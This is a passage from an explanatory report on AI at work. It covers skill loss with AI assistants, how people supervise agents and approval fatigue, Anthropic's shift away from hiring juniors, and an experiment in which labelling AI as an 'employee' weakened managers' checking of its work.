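The best workers had supplied the examples the assistant learned from, but gained little from it. They also followed its suggestions more often over time, even though the quality of their conversations fell slightly. If they contribute fewer solutions of their own, later versions of the assistant will have less to learn from when customers bring new problems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no sign of this during their study. A firm that wants to avoid it might show its best workers fewer suggestions, or pay them for solving problems the assistant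 can't.

### Whether people use hints and learning modes

AI developers offer settings meant to teach, such as Claude Code's Learning and Explanatory modes and ChatGPT's Study Mode. Researchers cannot easily tell from ordinary usage data whether these settings preserve workers' skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that these data cover huge numbers of people but mostly record them using skills they already have. Controlled studies can measure whether people form new skills, but only on a small scale.

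The recent controlled studies mostly involve students or online volunteers, and their results favour hints over answers. In one set of experiments, 1,222 people solved short arithmetic or reading problems, some of them with an AI assistant that the researchers withdrew after about ten minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that in the reading experiment, people who had lost the assistant solved 76 percent of the remaining problems, while people who had never had it solved 89 percent. Those who had lost the assistant also skipped more problems. According to the review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), the drop was largest among people who had asked for answers instead of hints.

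People don't forget how to read in ten minutes, so the participants had probably lost motivation or needed time to adjust, more than they had lost skill. They also chose whether to ask for hints. The experiments are better evidence that people quickly get used to help than that AI weakens abilities they already have.

Small changes in convenience can affect how often people ask for help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles and could request assistance in the middle phase. They requested it more often when it was easier to get, and those who requested it did worse once it was removed. A workplace tool could therefore encourage practice by asking for a first attempt or giving a partial hint before the full answer, similar to the cognitive forcing designs Buçinca and colleagues tested. But workers with a deadline may try to bypass these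 steps.

People often say they want to learn from an AI tool but then ask it for the answer. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), a survey of 330 students, 65.6 percent wanted an AI tutor to give hints so they could keep thinking, and only 3 percent wanted it to tell them the answer. Yet most of the Turkish students with an unrestricted chatbot asked it for answers. These were different students, but the contrast is a reason not to rely on what people say they would do.

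Learning from an AI tool is also harder work than getting answers from it. *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026) compared high-school students who used AI as a tutor with students who had it solve problems for them. The tutored students did more active thinking but also showed more signs of stress. If a learning mode is optional, a tired worker has to choose the more stressful setting to use it, when the benefit may not appear for months.

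Users may be able to get answers from a learning mode without switching it off. In manual tests of commercial learning modes reported in *TeachLM* (2025), OpenAI's gave away answers with very little prompting, though the company may have changed it since. Banning AI outright doesn't work well either. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's study, 35 percent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after clearer warnings. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026), a paper on AI in education, argues that restrictions provoke a backlash and that tutors should instead notice when learners bypass the work and help them reflect on it.

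A manager cannot tell from finished work which workers are using AI to skip practice. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted output but differ greatly in what they have learned. The study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in practice records were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to elite competitions that prohibit AI. These competitions may select people who use AI to practise better, and the prospect of competing without AI may also encourage them to do so. The study was observational, so it cannot separate these explanations.

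A firm could apply the same idea by separating practice from production. Workers would use the fastest tool for customers' problems and spend a few hours a month on practice cases without it. A busy firm would find this practice easy to cut, because it would take up working time now, while the benefit would come later and might go to another employer if the worker left.

Some workers already do tasks by hand to stay sharp. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them, and some said they occasionally did this even when they knew Claude could do the task. One senior engineer, who had learned to program without AI, thought people starting their careers would need to make a deliberate effort to keep improving. Firms that adopt AI may also be hiring fewer beginners.

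### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Several of the engineers doubted that losing these skills mattered. One admitted that their programming skills were fading but said "I just don't need them anymore!" and expected they could recover them if necessary. Another rejected the idea of getting rusty because it assumes programming will one day go back to how it was before AI. Others pointed out that programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand, until newer programming languages did it for them. Software development carried on even though most programmers then lost a deep understanding of memory.

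Shen and Tamkin accept part of this argument. They left code-writing questions out of their quiz because a programmer who forgets the exact form of a command can ask an AI or look it up. They tested debugging, code reading and concepts because people need these to judge code they did not write.

The comparison with memory management works best for tasks that software does reliably. Programmers can safely forget how to manage memory because they rarely have to check whether the language has done it properly. But they still have to check what AI agents produce, and the mistakes that remain are increasingly ones that only an expert would notice. Some of the engineers at Anthropic worried that using Claude means they stop practising the skills they need to supervise it.

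It is also hard to predict which skills lead to others. An engineer who debugs a difficult problem by hand reads a lot of code unrelated to the fault, and so learns how the whole system fits together. If an AI goes directly to the fault, the engineer saves an afternoon but misses that lesson. A senior engineer who already understands the system loses little, but a junior engineer may never learn enough to supervise the AI. Junior engineers may be able to learn the system faster in other ways, such as by asking the AI to explain it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the two programmers who questioned the assistant about its code had the highest scores, but two people are far too few to show that this would work over a career.

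Once an AI does a task cheaply and reliably, practising it by hand makes sense only if the worker enjoys it, needs the skill when the AI is unavailable, or uses the skill to do something the AI cannot.

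## How people supervise AI agents, and who is left to do it

When an agent takes over a task, someone still has to tell it what to do and decide whether to accept the result. Suppose a support worker who used to investigate invoice complaints now supervises an agent that investigates them. She tells it to find every customer who paid the wrong tax last month and send refunds. She answers its question about whether to include closed accounts, and later approves its request to send 40 refunds. She then reads its summary, notices that two customers appear twice, and corrects those entries by hand.

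This work takes different skills. When she did the investigating, she could decide how to handle closed accounts as she found them. Now she has to anticipate them or rely on the agent to ask. She also has to judge steps from descriptions instead of from having done them, and look for mistakes in work that reads well. Repairs still require her old skills, often on the hardest cases, and she has had less recent practice. Parasuraman and colleagues made a similar point about automation in general, and Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, traces it to cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science from the early 1980s.

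Even everyday tasks can be hard to supervise. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to oversee an agent that operates a web browser. Participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, listing every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and calculating what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got the pizza wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipes in five of ten and the aquarium calculation in ten of twelve.

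In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. In most of the failed recipe lists, the agent had not scrolled through the site's appetiser section, a mistake that is harder to spot because the supervisor has to notice something the agent never looked at. Some participants also changed what they wanted after seeing the first answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore expect people to keep reviewing agents' work even as the models improve.

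### Human attention as the bottleneck

In their October 2026 study of Anthropic's workforce, Wilmers and colleagues describe a company where supervising agents has become a large part of the work. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park 2026), a Korean summary, lists the study's sources: employment records, logs of AI use, counts of output, a staff survey, messaging patterns, calendars, interviewers' score cards for new hires, and interviews with 17 employees. Anthropic published totals and charts but not the underlying data, so outsiders cannot reproduce the results.

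Agents' total working hours overtook employees' in March 2026, and by August agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to one. The count covers only sessions that employees ran interactively. It adds together the hours of agents working in parallel, leaves out waits longer than 30 minutes, and assumes each employee works 40 hours a week. An engineer who runs 12 agents for half an hour therefore adds six agent hours. The ratio roughly indicates how much activity each person has to keep track of, but it doesn't mean the agents do the work of six people.

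Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that agents also spent about 80 percent of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person. In an hour-long session, that would be 12 minutes of work and 48 minutes of waiting. Doubling the model's speed would save only six minutes, while halving the person's response time would save 24. But an idle agent costs far less than an idle employee, and Hochstein points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

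Reading the output is a bigger problem. The study estimated how long an employee would need, at 250 words a minute, to read everything their agents produce in a week.

| Department | Hours of reading | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

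An engineer who read for ten hours a week would get through about 2 percent of the output. Nobody needs to read all of it, since much of it is presumably intermediate work, but code takes longer to read than ordinary prose. Engineers have to choose what to read, and they can choose well only if they know where mistakes are likely and how serious those mistakes would be.

Agents give the people supervising them little help in judging which requests are urgent. One engineer compared them to children who announce "I need my juice box opened" with the same urgency as a child with a bleeding finger. Employees have responded by building tools to manage their agents, including an agent that sorts other agents' requests. Wilmers and colleagues call such work "meta-work". It includes writing reusable instructions, planning and reviewing other agents' work, and monitoring dashboards. Meta-work rose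 from 10 to 22 percent of interactive sessions, and Hochstein puts it at 29 percent in the infrastructure group, the highest of any group.

Employees also hand some of the checking to AI. In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, says that Claude checks her team's code for style, fixes bugs and adds tests. People review the parts that need particular expertise, such as legal risk, security-sensitive code and whether the product is good. Fung expects this division of work to change with each new model.

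By Park's account, the number of code changes per engineer reached 5.1 times its December 2025 level, but the extra output does not seem to have lowered the quality of the code so far. The study compared code that agents wrote with code that the same people wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. Colleagues were no more likely to delete or reverse the agents' code. But people reverse only the mistakes they notice, and a flaw in code that nobody has read closely could go unnoticed for longer than the 90 days over which the study tracked deletions.

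### Shared plans and easy takeover

If attention is scarce, a good interface should direct it to the points where a person can change the result most. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype built for this purpose, the same one the 12 employees used. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent to book a shuttle to work.

Before acting, the agent shows its plan as a list of steps in plain language. The employee corrects the booking link, clarifies the pick-up point and presses "Accept". Correcting the plan takes seconds, while making the same correction after the agent has finished could waste minutes or hours of its work. Editing the plan also lets people use what they know about the job. For example, if someone asks for a laptop charger, the agent might plan to search Amazon, but the user may know that only Microsoft sells the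 official one.

During the booking, the employee can pause the agent, choose a different seat in the agent's browser window and let it continue. The agent stops to get payment details and approval for the booking. At the end, the employee can check the result against a record of each action, with screenshots.

The employee can then save the plan. Like the support assistant's suggestions, a saved plan passes on what one worker knows, because anyone who reuses it gets the right link even if they didn't know it.

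Such tools also differ in which tasks they leave to the person. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for scientists that puts the plan inside the document they are working on and lets either the scientist or the agent carry out each step. A scientist might have the agent search for papers but decide personally which ones matter. Magentic-UI assigns steps to the user only when it needs clarification or its agents have tried and failed. Mozannar and colleagues chose this rule to interrupt people as little as possible, but it leaves the user with whatever the agents could not do, as in Licklider's semi-automatic systems.

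People who plan a task with an AI agent still need to check the result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite earlier research finding that Cocoa's users spent more time inspecting output than on any other kind of interaction, and that involving people in an agent's planning did not help them trust the agent appropriately.

### Summaries that make mistakes easier to find

The 12 employees found Magentic-UI's record of actions long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three kinds of summary with another 12 people: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a summary based on citations, and one based on the task specification. People found the fewest errors with the flowchart and the most with the specification-based summary, which they also liked best.

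The flowchart may have done badly because it drew attention to the agent's method. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can visit the right aquarium website, open the right page and still copy the wrong price, and a flowchart of those steps would look fine. A list of requirements prompts the reader to ask whether the price covers two adults and two children, one of them aged two. People still wanted to see some of the process because they felt lost without it.

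The researchers then built a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations.

These are small studies of short web tasks, so the figures could easily change with more participants. But they suggest a risk for firms. A manager who sees only that checking has become quicker might give each worker more agents to oversee, or keep fewer workers, even though the workers are no better at catching mistakes. The workers might not object, since they would feel surer of their decisions.

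### How often an agent should ask for approval

A checkpoint is a point where the agent stops until a person approves the next step. Mozannar and colleagues had no data on the right moment to interrupt someone, so they settled on their rule by trying out the system informally. In principle, a checkpoint is worthwhile if

p × q × L > c

where p is the probability that the step is wrong, q is the probability that the person catches the mistake, L is the loss it would cause and c is the cost of the interruption.

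Suppose the refund agent gets 1 percent of refunds wrong, the worker catches half of the mistakes, and each interruption costs $2 of working time. If the firm loses the full amount of a mistaken refund, checking a $2,000 refund saves 0.01 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $10 on average, so the agent should ask the worker. Checking a $40 refund saves only 20 cents, so the agent should go ahead without asking. Whether a refund can be undone matters as much as its amount. If the firm can easily cancel a refund until midnight, the loss, L, is only the trouble of cancelling it, and the worker could check the whole day's refunds together before then.

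But q depends on how often the agent asks. A worker with an hour a day for approvals can spend three minutes on each of 20 requests, but only six seconds on each of 600. If the agent is right 99 percent of the time, a worker who approves all 600 without reading them will be right 594 times, and can easily get used to clicking "approve". This is known as approval fatigue. If it lowered q from 50 to 5 percent, checking the $2,000 refund would save only $1 on average instead of $10. Adding checkpoints for small refunds can therefore weaken the checks on large ones, even though the tool appears to give the worker more control.

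An agent that rarely asks for approval causes a different problem. Suppose it works alone all morning and then asks whether to send 40 refunds totalling $9,000. The worker hasn't seen which accounts it checked or how it treated the closed ones, so she can either trust it or redo much of the work. Most of the employees who tried Magentic-UI wanted to do something else while it ran and come back later, but one said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back".

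A firm can avoid some of this by asking for approval rarely and providing better evidence each time. The request for the 40 refunds could show each one beside the original invoice and the tax rule, with the largest and most unusual first. It could also list the choices the agent made along the way, such as leaving out closed accounts. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that some decisions are too minor to justify an interruption when the agent makes them but still affect the answer. As requests increase, people's attention probably drops faster in some jobs than in others, so a firm would have to measure it. It could add a few deliberately wrong requests to the queue and count how many of them people approve.

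### Why Anthropic hires a smaller share of juniors

Choosing which 2 percent of an agent's work to read, or spotting an odd refund, takes judgement that people mostly gain from experience. Anthropic's hiring has shifted toward more experienced people. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, juniors in its technical departments fell from 27 to 9 percent of new hires and from 21 to 14 percent of all staff.

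Core technical teams began discussing a falling need for juniors in January 2026, and by April the engineering and research teams had made junior hiring a lower priority. In a survey that month, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. An automatic classification of thousands of interviewers' score cards showed that interviewers increasingly emphasised autonomy and judgement relative to technical knowledge and the ability to carry out a task. Hochstein thinks this is because managers now believe agents can do the well-defined tasks that juniors usually do, but don't yet trust agents to work as independently as a senior engineer.

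Technical knowledge may still matter. Fung looks for creative engineers with a sense for products and engineers with deep expertise in computer systems, and cares less about how much code someone can produce. Interviewers may mention technical knowledge less often because they expect every serious candidate to have it.

These figures are shares, and Anthropic was growing fast. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the study as reporting that the company tripled in size in a year and that technical hiring kept growing, though more slowly than hiring in sales, finance and recruiting. Technical staff fell only from 61 to 56 percent of the company. Anthropic therefore probably employs more junior technical staff than it did in early 2025, though they make up a smaller share. It may still be hiring fewer juniors, since technical hiring would have had to triple to offset the drop in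 their share of those hires from 27 to 9 percent.

AI may not be the only reason for the change. A company that has become famous can attract more experienced applicants, and one growing this fast may want people who need little training. Promotions could also have lowered the junior share of existing staff, though not of new hires. Managers may be quick to credit AI at a company where one employee described pressure to "use Claude for everything". Anthropic also sells the agents whose effects it is measuring, so it has an interest in showing that they can do a lot of work.

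Juniors made up 26 percent of hires in the non-technical departments by mid-2026, and Park reports no large change there. If Anthropic had become choosier everywhere, the junior share should have fallen in those departments too. The timing also fits the managers' explanation, because advertisements for junior technical jobs fell particularly sharply after December 2025, just as agents were taking on more of the coding. AI probably reduced Anthropic's demand for junior engineers, but the study cannot separate that effect from other changes in the market for engineers, or show how many more juniors the company would have hired without AI.

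### Who gains when supervision becomes the job

Experienced workers gain most directly. They can specify a task because they have seen it go wrong before, and they can often tell from a short summary which part they need to read. An agent lets them apply that knowledge to far more work. Their advantage is smaller where a checklist or a second AI can do the checking. Some of them will also miss doing the work themselves. In the April survey, a fifth of answers about how AI had changed people's days described a shift from doing the work to "managing Claudes".

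People who understand what a product needs but previously couldn't build it also gain. Fung's product managers now write a lot of code. Engineers therefore face more competition for the simpler parts of their work, though someone still has to review the product managers' code where it affects security.

Existing employees can sometimes move to other work when an agent takes over their tasks. One team at Anthropic wrote short text for the company's website, including the greetings on Claude's home page. When AI began writing this text in spring 2026, the team moved to writing prompts and tests for Claude, where a sense for good wording is still useful. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that employees with at least a year at the company were 50 percent more likely to change departments in any given month of 2026 than in 2025.

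The people who lose most are those whose main strength is carrying out instructions written by someone else, and beginners who haven't yet had the chance to develop other strengths. Anthropic gives its staff shares in the company, tracks which jobs are at risk and moves people into new roles, but Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that these measures don't help people the company never hires. Hochstein worries that if the whole industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of senior engineers.

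The juniors who do get hired start contributing sooner. New engineers on Fung's team ship code within their first week. But they may have fewer chances to learn from colleagues, because the team now usually asks Claude about a piece of code before looking for the person who wrote it. In an earlier Anthropic study, some employees said they worked less with colleagues as they used AI more.

Anthropic could reassign people easily because it was growing quickly. At a firm that keeps its technical staff at 100, the same fall in the junior share, from 21 to 14 percent, would mean seven fewer junior jobs. A team at such a firm that lost its tasks to an agent could move only if another department had vacancies.

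## How calling AI an employee changes the way managers check its work

Some firms give an AI agent a name, a job description, performance targets and a place on the organisation chart, and call it an AI employee. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a senior executive at a logistics company who describes its agent as "technically an equivalent peer on your team". The bank BNY Mellon says it has "digital employees" working on payments.

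Wiles and colleagues illustrate the practice with Heath Ledger, an imaginary agent in a finance department. When an invoice arrives, the agent extracts the amount and due date, matches the invoice to a purchase order, and drafts a memo recommending that the firm approve, reject or hold it. It can request missing documents by itself, but a manager has to sign off before the firm pays. Heath Ledger has a job title and gets monthly performance reviews. If the firm called the same software an "invoice tool", the manager would still have to sign off, but might read the memos more or less carefully.

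### From Lattice's digital workers to today's charts

Lattice, which makes human resources software, tried to build the idea of AI employees into its product in 2024. On 9 July its chief executive announced that Lattice would be the first to give "digital workers" official employee records. Franklin promised that customers could train these agents and assign them goals, performance metrics and a manager (*Today, Lattice Makes History and Leads the Way in Responsible Employment*, 2024). Technology executives said the plan "disrespects the humanity of your real employees" (Rogelberg, *A $3 billion software unicorn scrapped its plan to give AI ‘workers’*, 2024). Lattice dropped the feature three days after the announcement.

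Franklin later said critics had misunderstood her. In HR Brew's *Lattice CEO explains ‘big misunderstanding’ over AI rollout* (2024), she said she had wanted to put a human in charge of each AI and hold that person accountable for it. The chart would have shown AI in a different colour from people.

Other firms have since adopted the practice. Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 HR and finance managers, most of them in the United States, in January 2026. Thirty-one percent said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 percent said their company lists AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. The 23 percent may include firms that do little more than show an agent as one step in a process. The researchers recruited managers through a professional network, so the figures may not hold for firms in general.

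### An experiment with three authors

About a week after the survey, the researchers invited the same managers to review five documents containing planted errors. HR managers got job descriptions, and finance managers got budget documents. They had 20 minutes to flag as many errors as they could. Everyone in the same field saw the same documents, but the introduction, chosen at random, named one of three authors:

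- An AI tool. The manager had recently started using it and had drafted the documents with it.
- An AI employee called ALEX-3. It had been the manager's direct report for six months, appeared on the department's organisation chart, and had drafted the documents.
- A human employee called Alex, who had also been a direct report for six months, appeared on the chart, and had drafted the documents.

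The managers then decided whether to ask for another reviewer. Almost everyone did when asking carried no penalty, so the researchers asked again with reward tickets at stake. Managers who requested a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Finally, the managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the organisation's leaders.

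Of the 1,261 managers, 857 returned for the experiment and 813 passed an attention check. Among these 813, calling the author an AI employee instead of an AI tool had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. Managers in both groups caught about 41 percent of the errors on average. Given the margin of error, the AI employee label is unlikely to have lowered that average by more than about four percentage points.

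The label did make a difference among managers who said in the survey that their company lists AI agents on a chart. The table shows the average for those in the tool group and the estimated results for the other two groups.

| Managers in firms with AI on a chart | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 37% | 30% | 42% |
| Accuracy score (F1) | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
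| Requested another review despite the risk of losing tickets | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% | 57% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% | about 0 |

The accuracy score combines recall, the share of errors that a manager caught, with precision, the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

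Wiles and colleagues report that calling AI an employee reduced managers' error catching by 16 percent, based on a fall in F1 score from 0.44 to 0.37. F1 combines the share of errors caught with precision, the share of flagged items that are real errors, so a manager who flags every line catches all the errors but scores low on precision. The share of errors caught fell by about 19 percent, from 37 to 30 percent. Requests for another review were 22 percentage points, or 44 percent, higher than in the group where AI was called a tool. The shift in responsibility is less certain, because the difference between firms with and without AI on an org chart is significant only at the 10 percent level.

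### Why a job title could weaken checking

Wiles uses the example of a spreadsheet to explain the effect in Human Resources Director's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. Someone who finds a mistake in their spreadsheet thinks they made it, but if they call the spreadsheet Steve, they may come to think Steve made it. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that one firm interviewed for the study has an agent called Kevin, and when something goes wrong, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake.

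A firm can retrain a human employee who makes mistakes, withhold their bonus or dismiss them. It can change or switch off an AI system, but the AI has no pay or career to lose. One manager told the researchers that nobody would give the AI a poor performance review, but still thought its errors were "on the technology" and not on the person using it. Managers feel that part of the responsibility has moved to the AI, although only people and the firm can face the consequences. Wiles and colleagues call this gap an accountability wedge.

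Wiles thinks managers who checked less felt that checking was "already not my job". They did not seem to trust the AI more. Calling it an employee did not make managers noticeably more confident about signing off, and in firms with AI on the org chart, it made them more likely to want a second opinion.

This doesn't seem to happen with every subordinate. In firms with AI on an org chart, managers who thought a person had written the documents caught more errors and requested fewer extra reviews than those who thought an AI tool had. Managers across the sample were also more willing to coach Alex than to give feedback on the AI tool. They may check a person's work partly to help that person improve, or because they expect to answer for their staff. Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treat an AI employee neither as a tool nor as a human subordinate.

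Other experiments seem to point in the opposite direction. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies in which about 1,800 people considered a mistake by a two-member team processing bank loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The scenarios left unclear which member had caused the mistake. On a 100-point scale, participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined themselves as the human. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people blamed the AI less because they thought it had less freedom to choose.

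The two sets of results can both be right. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one, while Wiles and colleagues mainly compared an AI employee with an AI tool. The loan scenarios also described harm that had already happened, whereas the managers were approving documents before anything had gone wrong. If people blame an AI more when they think it makes its own choices, giving it a job title and a place on the organization chart might shift blame to it by suggesting that it does. Neither experiment tested this directly.

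AI companies tend to put the responsibility on the user. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) quotes OpenAI telling users of its agent that "you're always in control". A manager could therefore be responsible for an agent's work under the seller's terms and the firm's own rules, but still feel that the agent is responsible.

### Whether the chart is the reason

Wiles and colleagues asked about charts before the experiment and assigned the labels at random, so the comparison between ALEX-3 and the tool is fair among managers whose firms list AI on a chart, apart from chance differences. But they did not choose which firms list AI on a chart, and those firms differ from the rest in several ways.

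| | No AI on a chart | AI on a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Company has more than 10,000 employees | 17% | 31% |
| Respondent is a manager, below director level | 30% | 43% |
| Respondent's boss encourages AI use | 53% | 71% |
| Leaders present AI as a teammate | 24% | 51% |
| Company discourages AI use | 9% | 18% |

Any of these differences might explain why the label mattered only in some firms. For example, junior managers may be more used to passing doubtful work upwards, and large companies have more people to pass it to. The researchers checked whether the label also had a larger effect on daily AI users, or on people in technology firms or firms with at least 1,000 employees, and found no similar pattern. These checks make some explanations less likely, but they don't cover seniority or the boss's attitude. The last row is also puzzling, because firms that put AI on a chart seem unlikely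 to discourage its use. Some respondents may have been describing different departments, or misread a question.

The small number of managers is a bigger problem. If 23 percent of the 813 had AI on an org chart, the main results come from about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label. According to the experiment's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the researchers planned to balance the groups by the managers' field, how often they review work and how often they use AI, but not by whether they had AI on a chart. Heil (2026), in a commentary also called *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, notes that the split by chart was not the researchers' main planned comparison and that some of the estimates are noisy. Researchers who compare enough subgroups will eventually find a difference by chance.

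The changes in accuracy, requests for review and responsibility all fit the same explanation, and the difference in requests is significant at the 1 percent level, so the results are less likely to be due to chance. But the outcomes are not independent. A manager who has caught few errors has a good reason to request another review, so one unusual group of managers could produce several of the results.

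The introductions also differed in more than the author's name. The tool group read that they had recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents with it, which made the documents partly their own work. The AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had written the documents after six months on the team, which may have made it seem reliable. The six months cannot explain everything, since the human Alex had been there just as long and managers checked his work more carefully than ALEX-3's. But the experiment tested a whole description of an AI employee, including its reporting line, so it cannot show what the name alone would do.

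A company could test whether the organization chart matters by listing the same AI agent on the charts of randomly chosen departments and leaving it off the others. It could then plant a few errors in the agent's work and count how many each department catches. Until someone runs this test, the results are good evidence that calling AI an employee can weaken checking in some firms, but weaker evidence that the charts are the cause.

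### Why the published figures differ

*Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) presented the results in *Harvard Business Review* in May. The summary on the website of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), where several of the researchers work, says 18 percent fewer errors were identified, rather than 16 percent. A July version of the paper still gave about 16 percent, according to *Human Resources Director*. Heil, who read a newer version in November, gives 17 percent.

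The estimate has hardly changed, and part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers measured accuracy. In the March version, F1 fell by 16 percent and the share of errors caught fell by about 19 percent. The 18 percent in the summary refers to errors identified, so it probably measures the share of errors caught, perhaps with slightly different data or adjustments.

The summary also omits that the 18 percent figure applies only to managers whose firms have AI on an organizational chart. It refers to a study of more than 1,200 managers and says that they found fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026) and *Should you give your AI agent a name or the blame* (Smith, 2026) give the same figure without mentioning this restriction. Many readers will have taken it as the average effect, which was close to zero.

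Press accounts of how the label affects workers' feelings need similar caution. In the March paper, the label had no significant effect on managers' worries about job security, but Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, reports that participants in the AI employee group were 7 percent more concerned about AI replacing them and had 10 percent less trust in how their workplace would use it. These figures may come from the survey, which found that managers were more worried and less trusting where leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate. Firms that present AI this way may also be planning to automate more, so managers could be worried about those plans rather than the label.

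### Treating AI as a teammate

Kropp, Bedard and colleagues say in their BCG summary that leaders present AI as an employee to make the technology feel less foreign to workers, or to show investors and customers that the firm is ambitious about AI. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, argues that firms should treat agents more like employees by giving them defined roles, clear limits and regular evaluations. He expects this to help leaders divide work between people and machines, and to help workers see what the agent is for. He also wants people to stay responsible for oversight, so he is recommending the practices used to manage employees more than the idea that AI is a colleague.

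The experiment found a small benefit from calling AI an employee. In the tool group, 58 percent of managers said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, and reading about ALEX-3 raised that share by 11 percentage points. The label did not make managers more eager to adopt AI, but about 89 percent of the tool group already wanted to, so there was little room for an increase. Most of the managers also liked AI, and the label might affect more reluctant workers differently.

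Presenting an agent as human-like could also change how people work with it. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Partners shared an online workspace where they could message each other, write text, and choose or generate images. The agent could do everything a human partner could except submit the finished ads.

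People working with AI produced 50 percent more ads per worker. Their text was better, but their images were worse and their ads were more alike. The researchers ran the ads on the social network X, where they appeared about five million times, and ads from the two kinds of team performed similarly overall. People with an AI partner delegated 17 percent more work and made 73 percent fewer direct edits to the text.

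The content of people's messages also seemed to affect their work. Pairs of people who exchanged more social messages, such as those that build rapport, produced more ads. But people who sent more of these messages to an AI partner produced fewer and worse ads, while those who kept to suggestions, instructions and planning did better. Participants who recognised that their partner was an AI sent fewer social messages and talked more about the task.

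This suggests that a work tool should make clear that it is software. A friendly name and personality may encourage people to spend time on politeness that helps with a colleague but not with an agent. However, Ju and Aral randomly assigned people's partners, not how people talked to them. People who were less focused on the task may have chatted more and made worse ads anyway. Everyone in the AI group also worked with an AI partner, so the higher output shows the benefit of having the agent, not of calling it a teammate. Researchers would need to give people the same agent with and without a human name, voice or personality to find out what those features add.

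A firm may be able to keep AI agents' roles clear without presenting the agents as human-like. In *Here's what the AI-native org chart could look like*, Stoller (2026) describes charts that could record each agent's position, system access and spending authority. Heath Ledger's entry could show that the software may schedule invoices but not release payments, and name the person who answers for its mistakes. Wiles and colleagues also recommend giving each agent an accountable human owner and setting minimum standards for reviewing important work.

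A reporting line alone may not be enough to make managers take responsibility for an AI's work. Managers in the experiment knew that ALEX-3 reported to them, but those in firms with AI on a chart still shifted responsibility to it. An owner might check more carefully if the firm also told them which parts of the work they had to read and what would happen if they missed a serious mistake. But the researchers did not test their recommendations. Kropp told Rogelberg that firms can keep naming AI and putting it on charts, as long as they manage the effect on people's behaviour.

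### What weaker checking does to the reviewer's job

Weaker checking can make a reviewer easier to replace, just as fading skills can. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier refund example caught 19 percent fewer errors because the firm called the AI an employee, the same drop found among managers in firms that put AI on their organization chart. The reviewer would then save the firm about $4,860 a month, slightly less than the $5,000 wage, although neither the AI nor the reviewer's ability had changed. The firm might conclude that the reviewer was no longer useful, when it could have restored the reviewer's value by calling the AI a tool.

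This calculation leaves out the second reviewer. Calling AI an employee also made managers ask for help more often, which was usually sensible because most had probably caught fewer than half of the errors. In firms with AI on an org chart, the label increased how often managers' requests for help matched their actual performance by about 17 percentage points.

Suppose that a second reviewer catches 37 percent of whatever errors remain. With the AI tool label, the first reviewer catches 37 percent and passes on half of the documents, so together they catch

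37% + 50% × 63% × 37% = about 49 percent.

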